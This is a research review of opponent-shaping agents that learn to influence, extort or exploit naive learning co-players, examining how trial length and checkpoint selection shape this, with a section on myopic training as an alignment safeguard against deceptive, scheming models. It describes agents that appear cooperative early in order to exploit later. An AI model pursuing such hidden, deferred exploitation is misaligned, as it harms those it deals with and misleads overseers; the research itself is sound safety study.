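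Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. Whether the incentivized episode is also a day depends on the training algorithm, and Carlsmith cites the 2020 experiments as evidence that the answer can be surprising. He is unsure whether even a policy gradient is safe, because an agent that starts on a good day gets more reward than it expected, and this might reinforce the policy that led there. For a policy like the one in those experiments, which can't observe what kind of day it is, this extra reward cancels out on average for the same reason that the bonus for past cooperation does.

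The incentivized episode can be no longer than the whole of training. If training runs from January to July, no update can respond to anything that happens in August. Within that limit, the designer has to look at every process that changes or selects the agent. With E = 1, the gradient may span a single episode while selection between agents depends on results from hundreds. A single number for the span can also hide how strong the pressure is, since the gradient may act thousands of times for each comparison the designer makes between two finished agents.

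Even a correct span describes only the pressure from training. Carlsmith stresses that training on ten-minute outcomes could still produce a model with much longer-term goals, if pursuing those goals leads to equally good outcomes within the ten minutes.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Most projects have some kind of outer loop, because researchers save copies of an agent during training (checkpoints), run several versions with different settings, and keep the best. Suppose that in the worked example, two agents trained with E = 1 have each spent 20 episodes with their own co-player. The first agent's learning rate is so low that it still rewards its co-player, which now cooperates with probability 0.9. The second agent's co-player now cooperates with probability 0.1.

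| How the designer scores them | Agent that rewards | Agent that exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Latest training episode | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| One episode with a fresh co-player | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Choosing agents by their latest training score would keep the one that rewards its co-player, and tuning the learning rate by that score would favour the low one. Both choices leave the agent's return unchanged but select for an effect that took 20 episodes to build up. The designer can avoid this by testing every candidate for one episode against identical fresh co-players. A test that lasts many episodes while the co-player learns is itself a trial.

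The strength of such selection is an open question. *Non-myopia stories* treats engineers' tuning as a weak form of meta-learning and says it is unclear whether this tuning selects strongly enough to make a model care about later episodes. Picking the best of 1,000 finished runs supplies about ten bits of selection, one for each halving of the candidates. Carlsmith considers researchers' trial and error much weaker than gradient descent, and weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

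This seems reasonable for a single choice at the end of a project. It is less convincing when selection happens often and acts directly on parameters, since PBT overcame gradient learning in the 2020 tests. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT has more control than most tuning methods because it copies parameters directly, many times in one run. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning can influence parameters only through the settings. Choosing a checkpoint selects parameters directly, but only once. However, if a team starts each round of training from the best checkpoint of the previous round, its selections can accumulate. If the co-players also carry over, the agent's influence on them can accumulate too.

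PBT remains in use. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) confirmed that copying alone, without tuning any settings, can greatly improve performance on simulated movement tasks because it spreads the results of lucky runs. They also found that selecting too often favours quick gains over long-term performance, which seems to contradict the 2020 result. The difference probably comes from how long a sacrifice takes to pay off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cooperating arrives on the next step, so even the shortest interval between selections can capture it. Frequent selection would have more difficulty exploiting a co-player that needs nine updates to repay the agent, unless the agent's score still reflected its earlier influence on the co-player.

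Doulazmi et al.'s method makes it hard to state a single horizon. It splits 32 agents into four groups that select at different rates, from every million steps to every 50 million, and lets successful agents move between groups. Using it with learning co-players would mean running several outer intervals at once. The method scores each agent by its average reward over 512 separate evaluation episodes, which is a better starting point than the last training reward. With a learning co-player, each evaluation would also need to start from a copy of the co-player that none of the candidates had influenced.

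## What changes in behaviour as the trial lengthens

Few experiments vary trial length and nothing else. Researchers usually settle on one length for a game and keep it, so most of the evidence comes from comparing methods that look different distances ahead but also differ in other ways. These are the main comparisons, with the cleanest first:

| Comparison | How far ahead the objective reaches | What else differs |
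|---|---|---|
| LOLA agents with more or less look-ahead | 1, 2, 3, 10 or 20 simulated co-player updates | step size, in the one-update runs only |
| Shaper trained for two formats | 50 or 100 episodes | rounds per episode |
| A naive language-model agent and ShapeLLM | 1 or 5 episodes | memory and training settings |
| LOLA and M-FOS | 1 simulated update, or 100 real ones | optimiser, earlier training, access to the opponent |

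Agents that look further ahead generally exploit a naive learner more. When two such agents play each other, they may cooperate fully or do almost as badly as two naive learners, depending on what each assumes about the other.

### More look-ahead, less cooperation

LOLA's look-ahead is the number of naive co-player updates it simulates before it improves the agent's own return. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of agents in the prisoner's dilemma with look-aheads of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20. They used LOLA-DICE, a later version of the rule, with exact gradients and 64 seeds. Pairs learned to cooperate with a few steps of look-ahead but ended up defecting with many.

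The agents with long look-ahead scored low because two extortionate policies were playing each other, not because they had learned to defect whatever happened. The researchers tested this by freezing a policy from the 20-step runs and training a new naive learner against it from a random start. The learner ended up cooperating on terms that favoured the frozen policy, which showed that the policy was extortionate.

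The fixed policy described earlier shows how this can happen. It cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. A naive learner does best by cooperating with it. But if two players use this policy and both cooperate in the first round, each cooperates with probability 0.6 in the second round, 0.36 in the third and about 0.08 in the sixth. With the discount of 0.95 from these experiments, each averages about 0.12 per round, where mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 0.

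Meulemans and colleagues explain the sweep by two opposing pressures. An agent gains by extorting a naive learner it can influence, but it gains by cooperating with an extortionist, because an extortionist rewards cooperation. By the condition in the first section, cooperating benefits an agent within an episode if it raises the other player's chance of cooperating next round by more than 1/(2γ), about 0.53 here. Cooperating with the example policy raises that chance by 0.6, which is enough. Cooperating with a learner that has given in doesn't benefit the agent within an episode, because that learner cooperates whatever happens.

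LOLA's simulation starts from the real co-player's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, so it still rewards cooperation, and the agent's gradient contains both the pressure to cooperate and the pressure to extort. After 20 updates, the simulated co-player behaves like a learner that has already been extorted, so only the pressure to extort remains.

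Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, agents trained against naive learners until they became extortionate, then turned cooperative when trained against each other. In the second, the researchers mixed LOLA's gradient with the ordinary gradient against the real co-player's current policy, which leaves out the co-player's learning. They gave the ordinary gradient no weight at look-aheads of 1 and 2, 25% at 3, 40% at 10 and 60% at 20. With this myopic term added, the agents with long look-ahead did better and became more cooperative. The test is slightly weaker than it would have been with a single fixed weight, because the researchers chose a separate weight for each look-ahead.

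The sweep isn't perfectly even, because the simulated updates had a step size of 10 in the one-update runs and 5 in all the others. One update of 10 moves the simulated co-player about as far as two updates of 5, so the two shortest look-aheads are nearly the same condition. How far the co-player moves may matter more than the number of updates. If so, 20 updates with a step size of 0.5 should still lead to cooperation, but none of these runs tests that.

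### Look-ahead is not trial length

It would be easy to read this sweep as evidence that longer trials cause mutual extortion, but look-ahead and trial length enter the objective differently. Write φ⁽ᴸ⁾ for the co-player's parameters after L simulated updates. The two objectives are

$$\text{look-ahead } L:\; R(\theta,\phi^{(L)}),\qquad\qquad \text{trial length } E:\; \sum_{e=1}^{E}R(\theta,\phi_e).$$

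LOLA's objective is the return from one imagined episode after all the simulated learning, while a shaper's objective is the sum of returns from every episode in the trial. In the worked example from the section on trial length, an agent must either always reward or always exploit its co-player. Under LOLA's objective, rewarding becomes the better choice once the look-ahead reaches 9. Under a summed return, the trial must last 18 episodes, because the early episodes, when rewarding gives a lower return than exploiting, count as much as the late ones.

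After the calculation, a shaper keeps its parameters fixed while the co-player actually goes through its E updates. A LOLA agent and its co-player instead take one step each, then both simulate again from their new parameters. What a LOLA agent predicts 20 updates ahead therefore doesn't have to happen, and in this experiment it mostly couldn't, because the simulation assumed a naive co-player and the real one was another LOLA agent.

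This mistaken assumption may do more damage than the long horizon. The MeVa players of Cooijmans and colleagues also look far ahead, but they predict the value of the learning that both players actually go through. In the Logistic Game, a higher discount factor brought more pairs to the outcome both players prefer. The two results are hard to compare directly, because both players rank the Logistic Game's two stable outcomes the same way and so have less to gain by extortion.

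### Agents trained for trials of different lengths

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of trial lengths is a by-product of the DUOS tournament. Lee and colleagues wanted to enter Shaper, but its original format was 100 episodes of 100 rounds and theirs was 50 episodes of 20. They therefore trained it in both. These are its scores in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in which mutual cooperation earns 3 and exploiting a cooperator earns 5:

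| Trained on | Tested on | Score per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes of 100 rounds | the same | 3.63 |
| 100 episodes of 100 rounds | 50 episodes of 20 rounds | 2.67 |
| 50 episodes of 20 rounds | the same | 2.97 |

The long-trial agent earned 0.96 less per round when moved to the short format, and retraining recovered a little under a third of that loss. So Shaper earned less in the short format even when it had trained for it. We'd expect this if influencing the co-player lowers Shaper's earnings at first, since a trial with half as many co-player updates leaves less time to make up the loss.

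However, each episode was also five times shorter, so Shaper had fewer rounds to observe each version of the co-player, and the co-player had less play to learn from. The last figure is also an average over only three seeds. In matching pennies, retraining recovered more than half of the loss in both roles, so the size of the effect also depends on the game.

In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive language-model agents ended up defecting at E = 1, while ShapeLLM exploited a naive co-player at E = 5. Richer observations within an episode don't explain the difference, since a naive agent with a record of the current episode still ended up in mutual defection.

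The two agents' training settings also differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and its clipping range, which limits how much PPO can gain by changing the policy in one update, was 0.0001 instead of 0.2. The researchers chose these settings to make training stable, but they also made the shaper change slowly while its co-player changed fast. An agent that changes slowly enough gives its co-player time to adapt to it, which could help the agent influence the co-player regardless of E. The experiments did not include a control agent with the shaper's memory and training settings but with returns cut after every episode.

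COALA-PG's CleanUp-lite experiments also used two trial lengths, 100 episodes against naive learners and 5 in mixed groups. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of trial length, because the mixed-group runs also used a different learning algorithm and optimiser, larger batches, and naive learners that started as copies of the trained agents.

### From one simulated update to a hundred real ones

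The widest gap in horizon is between one-step LOLA and M-FOS. Lu and colleagues ran both in the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner for 100 updates. They also ran M-MAML, a baseline that chooses its starting policy to maximise its return over the same 100 updates and then learns naively from there. The scores use the payoffs in this report's first table. Because each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff, we can work out from the two scores how often each player cooperated:

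| Agent facing the naive learner | Agent's score | Learner's score | Agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | 2% | 2% |
| LOLA, one step ahead | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | 73% | 74% |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | −0.745 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| M-FOS, policy gradient | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |

One-step LOLA already gets the learner to cooperate in most rounds. M-FOS gets it to cooperate nearly always and, when trained with a policy gradient, cooperates less in return. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA does worse because it looks only one step ahead, whereas M-FOS considers returns far in the future.

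That is plausible, but horizon isn't the only difference between M-FOS and LOLA. M-FOS trains its outer network on many trials before it is evaluated, while LOLA applies a hand-written rule from a random start. LOLA also has an exact model of the learner's update and differentiates through it, whereas M-FOS sees both players' policy parameters but has to learn how the learner changes them. LOLA has more information about its opponent and still gets less reward, so access to the opponent probably doesn't explain the gap, but M-FOS's earlier training might.

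M-MAML is the most useful control here because it has the same horizon as M-FOS and is also trained in advance. It scores about the same as LOLA. The important difference from M-FOS is probably that M-MAML chooses only its initial policy and then follows its naive gradient, whereas M-FOS can choose a new policy after every episode. A long horizon alone wasn't enough for a high score, because the agent also needed to keep responding as the learner changed.

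The optimiser can have an even larger effect than the table shows. Against LOLA instead of a naive learner, M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm exploited its opponent, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. M-FOS trained with a policy gradient scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, so both players cooperated about 97% of the time. The trials were 100 episodes long in both cases. The two objectives may have differed, because only the policy-gradient settings list a discount across episodes (0.99), but the difference seems too small to turn exploitation into cooperation.

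In the other matrix games, how much a long horizon helps depends on what it takes to exploit a learner. In matching pennies, LOLA earns only 0.02 per round from a naive learner, because it drifts towards playing both sides equally often, where neither player gains. M-FOS earns 0.20 by repeatedly drawing the learner into a habit and changing its own play before the learner adapts. In chicken, LOLA earns 0.94 and M-FOS 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. When an agent clearly intends to go straight, the learner does badly unless it swerves, so looking one update ahead is nearly enough.

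M-FOS looks further ahead than LOLA, but it lost when the two played chicken, earning −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After its first update, LOLA usually commits to going straight. M-FOS started from a random policy, so it was too late to stop this. Once M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it earned 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other received −85.96 each in a game where a crash scores −100, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

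### When the opponent changes and the length doesn't

Two more M-FOS experiments keep the long trial and change the opponent. In one, before each episode starts, the opponent sees the policy M-FOS will play and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best response. M-FOS still scored −0.71, and its policy came close to zero-determinant extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. Extortion strategies fix a linear relation between the two players' scores that favours the extortionist, while the other player still does best by cooperating. If the opponent always cooperated, a score of −0.71 would mean that M-FOS cooperated 71% of the time and the opponent scored −1.58.

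Lu and colleagues use this experiment to show where M-FOS's extra reward against a naive learner comes from. A player that always defects can't get less than −2 per round, so no policy can push a perfect best-responder below that. The naive learner got −2.14 because one gradient step takes it only part of the way to its best response, and M-FOS exploits the delay.

We can learn little about trial length from this result, though. The opponent responds before the episode's rewards arrive, so an agent with E = 1 would also get credit for that response and could learn extortion. The same problem arises with co-players that learn within an episode, because their learning also affects rewards before the episode ends.

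In the other experiment, M-FOS played against another M-FOS agent. Each scored −1.01, close to the score for full cooperation, with policies that looked much like tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues trained the agents only against naive learners at first, then gradually had them play each other instead. This schedule fits Meulemans and colleagues' explanation for LOLA, since the agents first learn to extort and then learn that cooperating is the best response to an extortionist.

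Without the schedule, the same trial length gives a very different result. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS only against naive learners and then had it play copies of itself, it came second from last among nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. With the schedule, it averaged 2.988 per round, where full cooperation scores 3. A designer therefore can't tell from E = 100 alone whether two trained agents will cooperate, and also needs to know whom they trained against.

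### Phases within a trial

A score averaged over a trial can hide large changes in behaviour. After an opening phase close to tit-for-tat, M-FOS alternates between extortion, which keeps the naive learner cooperating, and defection, which takes more from the learner while it still cooperates. The learner's policy swings back and forth in response.

This alternation isn't preparation for the end of the trial, because in matrix games M-FOS's outer network receives the two players' current policies but not the episode number. If the policies are the same at episodes 50 and 99, so is its input. A longer trial would contain more cycles of the alternation.

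COALA-PG agents behave differently. In the 20-episode trials of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent rarely defected at the beginning, while it was shaping its naive co-player, and exploited the co-player's cooperation towards the end. This resembles the best plan for a 20-episode trial in the worked example. It also fits the objective, because the return had no discount and the agent has no later reward to protect in the last episode. The agent's memory lets it track the trial's progress. We expect a longer trial to postpone exploitation by this kind of agent.

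DUOS's behaviour shifted more gradually, over 50 episodes. At first, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% and DUOS in only 16.4%. To test whether DUOS's final policy could have produced this result alone, Lee and colleagues replayed the trials with that policy fixed from the first episode, and the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The final policy therefore exploits a learner that already cooperates, and the earlier, more generous policies were needed to make it cooperative.

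This is the most direct evidence that the phases depend on each other. It also means that watching a trained agent for only part of a trial can be misleading. The first few episodes may look cooperative because the agent is building up the behaviour it will later exploit, and a snapshot from the end would show only that the agent defects a lot.

In the early phase, an agent can influence what its co-player learns without being generous, by controlling which experiences are available to it. In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma of Khan and colleagues, Shaper spent the first 20 or so episodes picking up nearly all of the coins, especially the ones that make a player defect. This left the co-player with mostly cooperative coins to collect. It got some reward when it met Shaper while holding them, and so learned to prefer them.

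Shaper can also change its behaviour once the co-player stops learning. In the test where the co-player stops updating after two episodes, Shaper switched to defecting, which is the best response whether the frozen co-player always cooperates or always defects. The Good Shepherd, whose policy can't change during a trial, kept playing as before.

A graph of training can look misleadingly like these phases. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that their language-model shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady, then slowly reduced it further. Those stages unfold over the whole of training, while the shaper's parameters are changing. They show how the agent learned to exploit its co-player, not that a finished agent goes through the same stages within five episodes.

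### When the co-player keeps learning

What happens if a trained shaper stays in place and its co-player goes on learning? Khan and colleagues tested this by freezing their trained agents and continuing the evaluation until the rewards settled, for 5,000 episodes in Coin Game and 1,000 in the gridworld games. Each cell gives the trained agent's reward per episode and then the naive learner's, averaged over 100 seeds:

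| Agent | Coin Game, standard test | Coin Game, 5,000 episodes | Gridworld prisoner's dilemma, standard test | Gridworld prisoner's dilemma, 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 5.21, −4.84 | 22.44, 21.49 | 21.94, 22.40 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.12, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 14.69, 24.93 |
| The Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 5.38, −3.31 | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.43, 25.43 |

The influence lasted. In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, the learner scored slightly higher against all three agents and each agent scored slightly lower, as we'd expect if the learner was still refining its response. The learner's gains were about one standard deviation across runs, and the agents' losses were well under one. Scores in gridworld matching pennies didn't change to two decimal places.

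Shaper had the opposite result in the Coin Game. Its reward rose by 0.58 per episode, while its co-player's fell by a further 1.49 despite thousands of extra updates. More time to learn doesn't necessarily help a co-player escape Shaper's influence, because each update still follows the co-player's short-term gradient, and Shaper's policy determines where that gradient leads.

These runs lengthen the test without changing the training objective. They show how durable a trained shaper's influence is, but not whether training with a longer trial would have produced a different agent. The same applies to DUOS, whose average tournament score was higher after 50 episodes than after 10 in all four matrix games. In stag hunt, for example, it rose from 3.05 to 3.42. The learning rule was the same at both points and had just had longer to work.

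## Who gains and who loses under short and long trials

A co-player that keeps learning may never escape a shaper's influence, so a designer needs to know whether that influence helps or harms the co-player. The table gives both players' scores for Shaper (Khan and colleagues) and ShapeLLM (Garcia Segura and colleagues). Scores are per episode in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, and per round in the other games.

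| Method and game | Two naive learners | Shaper, co-player | Combined, naive pair | Combined, with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper, gridworld prisoner's dilemma | 5.56, 5.56 | 22.44, 21.49 | 11.12 | 43.93 |
| ShapeLLM, stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 2.60 | 7.92 |
| ShapeLLM, cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 | 2.00 | 8.74 |
| ShapeLLM, chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
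| ShapeLLM, matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ShapeLLM, prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.06 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | −2.0, −2.0 | −0.1, −2.8 | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| Shaper, Coin Game | 0.47, 0.26 | 4.63, −3.35 | 0.73 | 1.28 |

The co-player gains in the first three rows and loses in the other five. The combined score rarely falls, though, and it rises in three of the five rows where the co-player loses. In Shaper's prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so the total rises even if only one of them cooperates. An increase in total reward from shaping therefore doesn't show that the co-player benefits.

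These scores come from the end of the co-player's learning, so they leave out what it earned earlier. It probably earned more early on in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a shaper usually has to be generous at first, but less early on in the gridworld version, because Shaper starts by taking most of the coins.

### Where both players gain

Shaper's gridworld trials last 500 episodes of 128 steps each. Neither player earns anything until both hold a coin and one of them starts a meeting. In the meeting, each player's mix of cooperate and defect coins sets its chance of cooperating. The coins then reappear and the players start again from new positions.

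Two naive learners collect about 1.5 coins each before a meeting, and only about 10% of those are cooperate coins. Khan and colleagues explain that a pair stuck in mutual defection can raise its reward only by meeting more often, so collecting more coins would waste time. Shaper starts by picking up about 3.5 coins per meeting, especially defect coins. This leaves the co-player with mostly cooperate coins, and it learns to prefer them. By the end, about 40% of Shaper's coins and 60% of the co-player's are cooperate coins, and the co-player earns nearly four times what it would earn with another naive learner.

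A control experiment rules out the simpler explanation that a new learner does well against any competent partner with a fixed policy. Khan and colleagues froze one agent from a fully trained naive pair and trained a new learner against it. The frozen agent earned 6.33 and the new learner 6.96, far below the scores with Shaper.

The co-player earned slightly more with the two other trained agents, 24.35 with The Good Shepherd and 23.88 with M-FOS, though those agents earned only about 16. This ranking is doubtful, because the paper's table of medians lists only 6.84 for The Good Shepherd's co-player. A median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean, and the reported standard deviation is 0.83, so the two figures can't describe the same runs. The M-FOS scores have the same problem. Shaper's medians in this game, 22.29 and 21.99, agree with its means, so the finding that both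 players gain from Shaper is more reliable.

ShapeLLM's stag hunt is a simpler example of how influence can help both sides. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average in a single round and hunting hare earns 1 + 2q, so stag is better only when q is above one half. Two naive learners that both start below one half push each other towards hare, and 90% of the naive pairs ended up hunting hare.

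An agent that hunts stag when q is 0.3 gives up 0.4 per round. With E = 1, training discourages this. With a longer trial, the agent can recover the loss once its behaviour has made stag the better choice for the co-player. The co-player's own updates then move it towards stag as well. Every ShapeLLM run ended with both players hunting stag.

For the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues needed to change the shaper's reward. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it would get by defecting against a cooperator, and left the other payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection, because the player with ordinary payoffs does better in any single round by defecting. With a shaper, all runs reached mutual cooperation. The higher payoff gave the shaper a reason to seek cooperation, and the long trial rewarded it for teaching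 the co-player to cooperate.

### Where the co-player pays

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the two final scores imply that Shaper cooperated in about 10% of rounds and its co-player in nearly all of them. Learning left the co-player 0.8 per round below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting, which requires no learning.

ShapeLLM's result is more extreme. The shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds, and the co-player in about 99% or more. Both were copies of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google. The co-player could have earned 1 more per round by defecting. But each of its updates used only 100 rounds, drawn from five parallel games, and at that rate of cooperation it would have defected about once per update at most, which gave it very little experience from which to learn that defecting earned more.

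Starting out less cooperative didn't protect the co-player from exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues chose co-players whose initial probability of cooperating was about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and these ended with payoffs of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 per round, respectively. The shaper cooperated for longer with the less cooperative ones before exploiting them.

In chicken, the shaper changes only which player wins. In every pair of naive learners, one player ends up going straight and gets 3, while the other swerves and gets 1. Their average is 2 because different runs favour different players. The shaper always goes straight, so its co-player loses the chance to win but does no worse than a naive learner that ends up swerving.

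Memory affects how much the co-player loses in the prisoner's dilemma. The Good Shepherd also trains on a long return, but its policy can't change during a trial. It scored −1.0 and its co-player scored −1.3, both better than a pair of naive learners. A fixed policy can't coax a learner into cooperating and then switch to plain defection, and a learner with enough time to adapt to it should get at least −2. A designer who wants the benefits of a long return might therefore consider withholding the agent's memory of earlier episodes.

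That doesn't work in Coin Game, where The Good Shepherd left its co-player with −4.17, even less than Shaper did. A player gets 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. The prisoner's dilemma has a safe strategy that limits a player's losses, but in Coin Game a player can avoid these losses only by reaching its own coins first. A fixed policy that is good at collecting coins can therefore keep lowering its co-player's score.

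A small part of that damage may come from the trained agent's competence rather than from shaping. Khan and colleagues found that trained agents could take the coins before a beginner reached them, leaving it too little reward to learn from, so they changed the players' view of the board to let beginners learn against competent opponents. A new learner facing a frozen naive agent then scored −0.3, so competence alone explains little of the −3.35. Shaper took a coin of its own colour more often when the co-player had just taken one of its own, 25% of the time compared with 15% at the start of an episode. The researchers think Shaper kept rewarding cooperation occasionally because a co-player that got nothing in return would probably learn to defect. The median scores in Coin Game are less extreme, at 3.46 for Shaper and −1.73 for its co-player, but the co-player still does worse than in a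 naive pair.

Long trials don't make this harm inevitable, since M-FOS and its co-player both gained in the same game, with 3.13 and 2.27.

### When every agent has a long trial

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, learning-aware agents cooperated with one another only if they also trained with naive learners. So giving every agent a long trial might prevent cooperation, even though it would leave no naive agent to exploit.

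The clearest version of this experiment uses exact gradients, 32 random seeds and five-number policies like those in The Good Shepherd. In a mixed group, playing naive learners moves an agent from defection towards extortion, and playing other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Without naive learners, all the agents hold their policies fixed until the trial ends, so an agent's gradient reflects no learning by the other player. If the agents start out defecting, nothing moves them away from defection.

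Meulemans and colleagues checked this by starting a mixed group at almost unconditional defection. After the first round, an agent that always defects can meet only two situations, one where its co-player has just cooperated and one where it has just defected. The only change that follows the gradient is to cooperate sometimes after the co-player has cooperated. This small reward for cooperation is enough to start shaping the naive learners. The agents learned it quickly and later learned to cooperate with one another, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. Tit-for-tat isn't one either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but agents that started from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

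This version matters because Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the mixed-group result with recurrent networks. It supports the explanation, although it comes from the same researchers.

Giving every agent E = 20 and updating them all at the end of the trial thus recreates the original problem over a longer period, because no agent's returns include the effects of its co-players' learning. To include those effects, some agents would have to update during other agents' trials. These naive learners can be simulated training partners, as they were here, where the researchers discarded their parameters after use. But the trained agents, though they cooperate with each other, will also have learned to extort any naive learner they meet later.

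That risk depends on the game. In CleanUp-lite, COALA-PG agents got naive co-players to do most of the river cleaning, yet those co-players earned more than they did with agents trained by the other two rules. The co-players also learned to fire fewer zaps, which freeze the other player for a few steps. But the other two rules were less successful at shaping, so this comparison doesn't establish that the co-players did better than they would have with another naive agent.

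Agents trained separately over long trials against naive learners also risk doing badly with one another. Khan and colleagues took agents trained this way, stopped all learning, and paired them in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma. Two Shapers earned 16.48 each, about three times a naive pair's score. Shaper and M-FOS earned only 7.32 and 5.08, and two copies of The Good Shepherd earned exactly 0 in all five seeds, which suggests that the two never completed a meeting.

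Larger groups give another reason to limit the number of shapers. Souly and colleagues found that total reward in a prisoner's dilemma with three to five players was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers became the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. But in the snowdrift game, where one player has to shovel for everyone, more shapers raised the total by helping to settle which naive learner did the work. Total reward is again a poor guide to how any one player fared, since in the five-player prisoner's dilemma a player who cooperates loses 1 while the others gain 8 between them.

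### The case for leaving the co-player's learning out

The argument for myopia in AI alignment starts from deception. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by Hubinger and a co-author, describes deception as giving up reward now to get more later. Its example is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but reduces its reward by 10 in the next. A myopic agent, which cares only about the current episode, presses the button. It does badly over time, but it also has no reason to behave well now so that it can do something else later.

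Shapers in the prisoner's dilemma make the same kind of sacrifice when they cooperate early and exploit the co-player later. If E = 1, training doesn't credit them for that sacrifice. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the co-player earns 0.10 per round when it is exploited and 1.00 when it isn't. In Shaper's, the corresponding payoffs are −2.8 and −2.0.

Hubinger accepts the drawback of this protection, and lists as one property of a suitably myopic agent that it should always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. With Shaper's payoffs, each copy would get −2 instead of the −1 it would get if both cooperated. Accepting this makes sense if the main concern is what a capable agent might do if it were patient. Carlsmith gives a related reason for caution, arguing that training on long episodes makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond them. That would be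 bad for the designer even if the co-player gained.

Payoffs also aren't enough to judge whether the influence is acceptable. Shaper made its gridworld co-player much better off by removing most of the co-player's alternatives while it was learning. A person in the co-player's position, or the owner of an agent in that position, might reasonably object even after seeing the final score.

Hubinger points out that training on short returns doesn't guarantee that an agent reasons myopically, so a myopic objective is weaker protection than it may seem. An agent might assume that its past selves faced the same choice and decided as it does now. If it refuses to press the button, it can then conclude that its predecessor also refused, so it gives up 1 but avoids losing 10. In the trial-length example, being kind reduces the agent's reward by 1, and each earlier episode of kindness adds 0.12 to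 the current one. By the tenth episode, an agent reasoning this way would credit kindness with 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, which is more than the 1 it gives up, and would start rewarding its co-player even though its return covers only one episode. The small networks in these experiments almost certainly don't reason like this, but a capable language model might.

### What a myopic objective gives up

Two myopic learners can get stuck in mutual defection. Results for naive pairs in the prisoner's dilemma support this, and in the stag hunt such pairs miss an outcome that both players prefer. A co-player whose partner did not try to shape it also earned less than one paired with a shaper, by 15.93 per episode in the gridworld game and 2.66 per round in the stag hunt.

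An agent trained on single-episode returns (E = 1) can still learn to cooperate if its co-player already reciprocates within the episode. Weis and colleagues trained such agents for half their episodes with another learner and for the other half with a strategy drawn at random. The agents learned to cooperate under two different learning algorithms, over ten seeds. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, although that comparison also dropped the pretraining that one of the algorithms used.

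Half of the training partners in this set-up are fixed strategies, so no naive learner has to be extorted along the way. The learners still shape each other within an episode, however. The experiment removes the need for a long trial but keeps the co-player's fast learning in the objective.

Another objection is that if training ignores everything after the co-player's update, someone else has to judge which actions will pay off later, and that person may judge worse than an agent that learns from results. MONA tries to keep some foresight without a long return by relying on a person's sense of whether each action is generally good. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses this approach in an interview with Filan (2025).

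Human approval would probably be enough for the stag hunt. An overseer can see that both players do best by hunting stag and can reward an agent for trying it, even while its partner hunts hare. The agent would then give up the 0.4 per round even though it gets no credit for what its partner learns. The gridworld game is harder because an overseer watching Shaper pick up nearly all the defect coins would probably disapprove. This looks like preparation to defect, and the overseer would not foresee that both players' rewards would roughly quadruple. Human approval limits influence to what the overseer understands, which protects the co-player from unexpected exploitation but also rules out unexpected benefits.

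### Letting the payoffs decide

Before choosing a trial length, a designer can check whether the trained agent earns more from mutual cooperation or from exploiting a cooperative partner. In ShapeLLM's games, the shaper's payoffs for these two outcomes were 4 and 3 in the stag hunt, and 6 and 4 in the cooperative prisoner's dilemma. The co-player gained in both games. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3 and 4, and the co-player lost nearly everything. The gridworld game is an exception because both players gained even though its meetings also reward exploitation, possibly because Shaper earns nothing unless its co-player keeps collecting coins and meeting it. The check is therefore more useful for identifying games where a long trial is risky than for predicting how much harm it will do.

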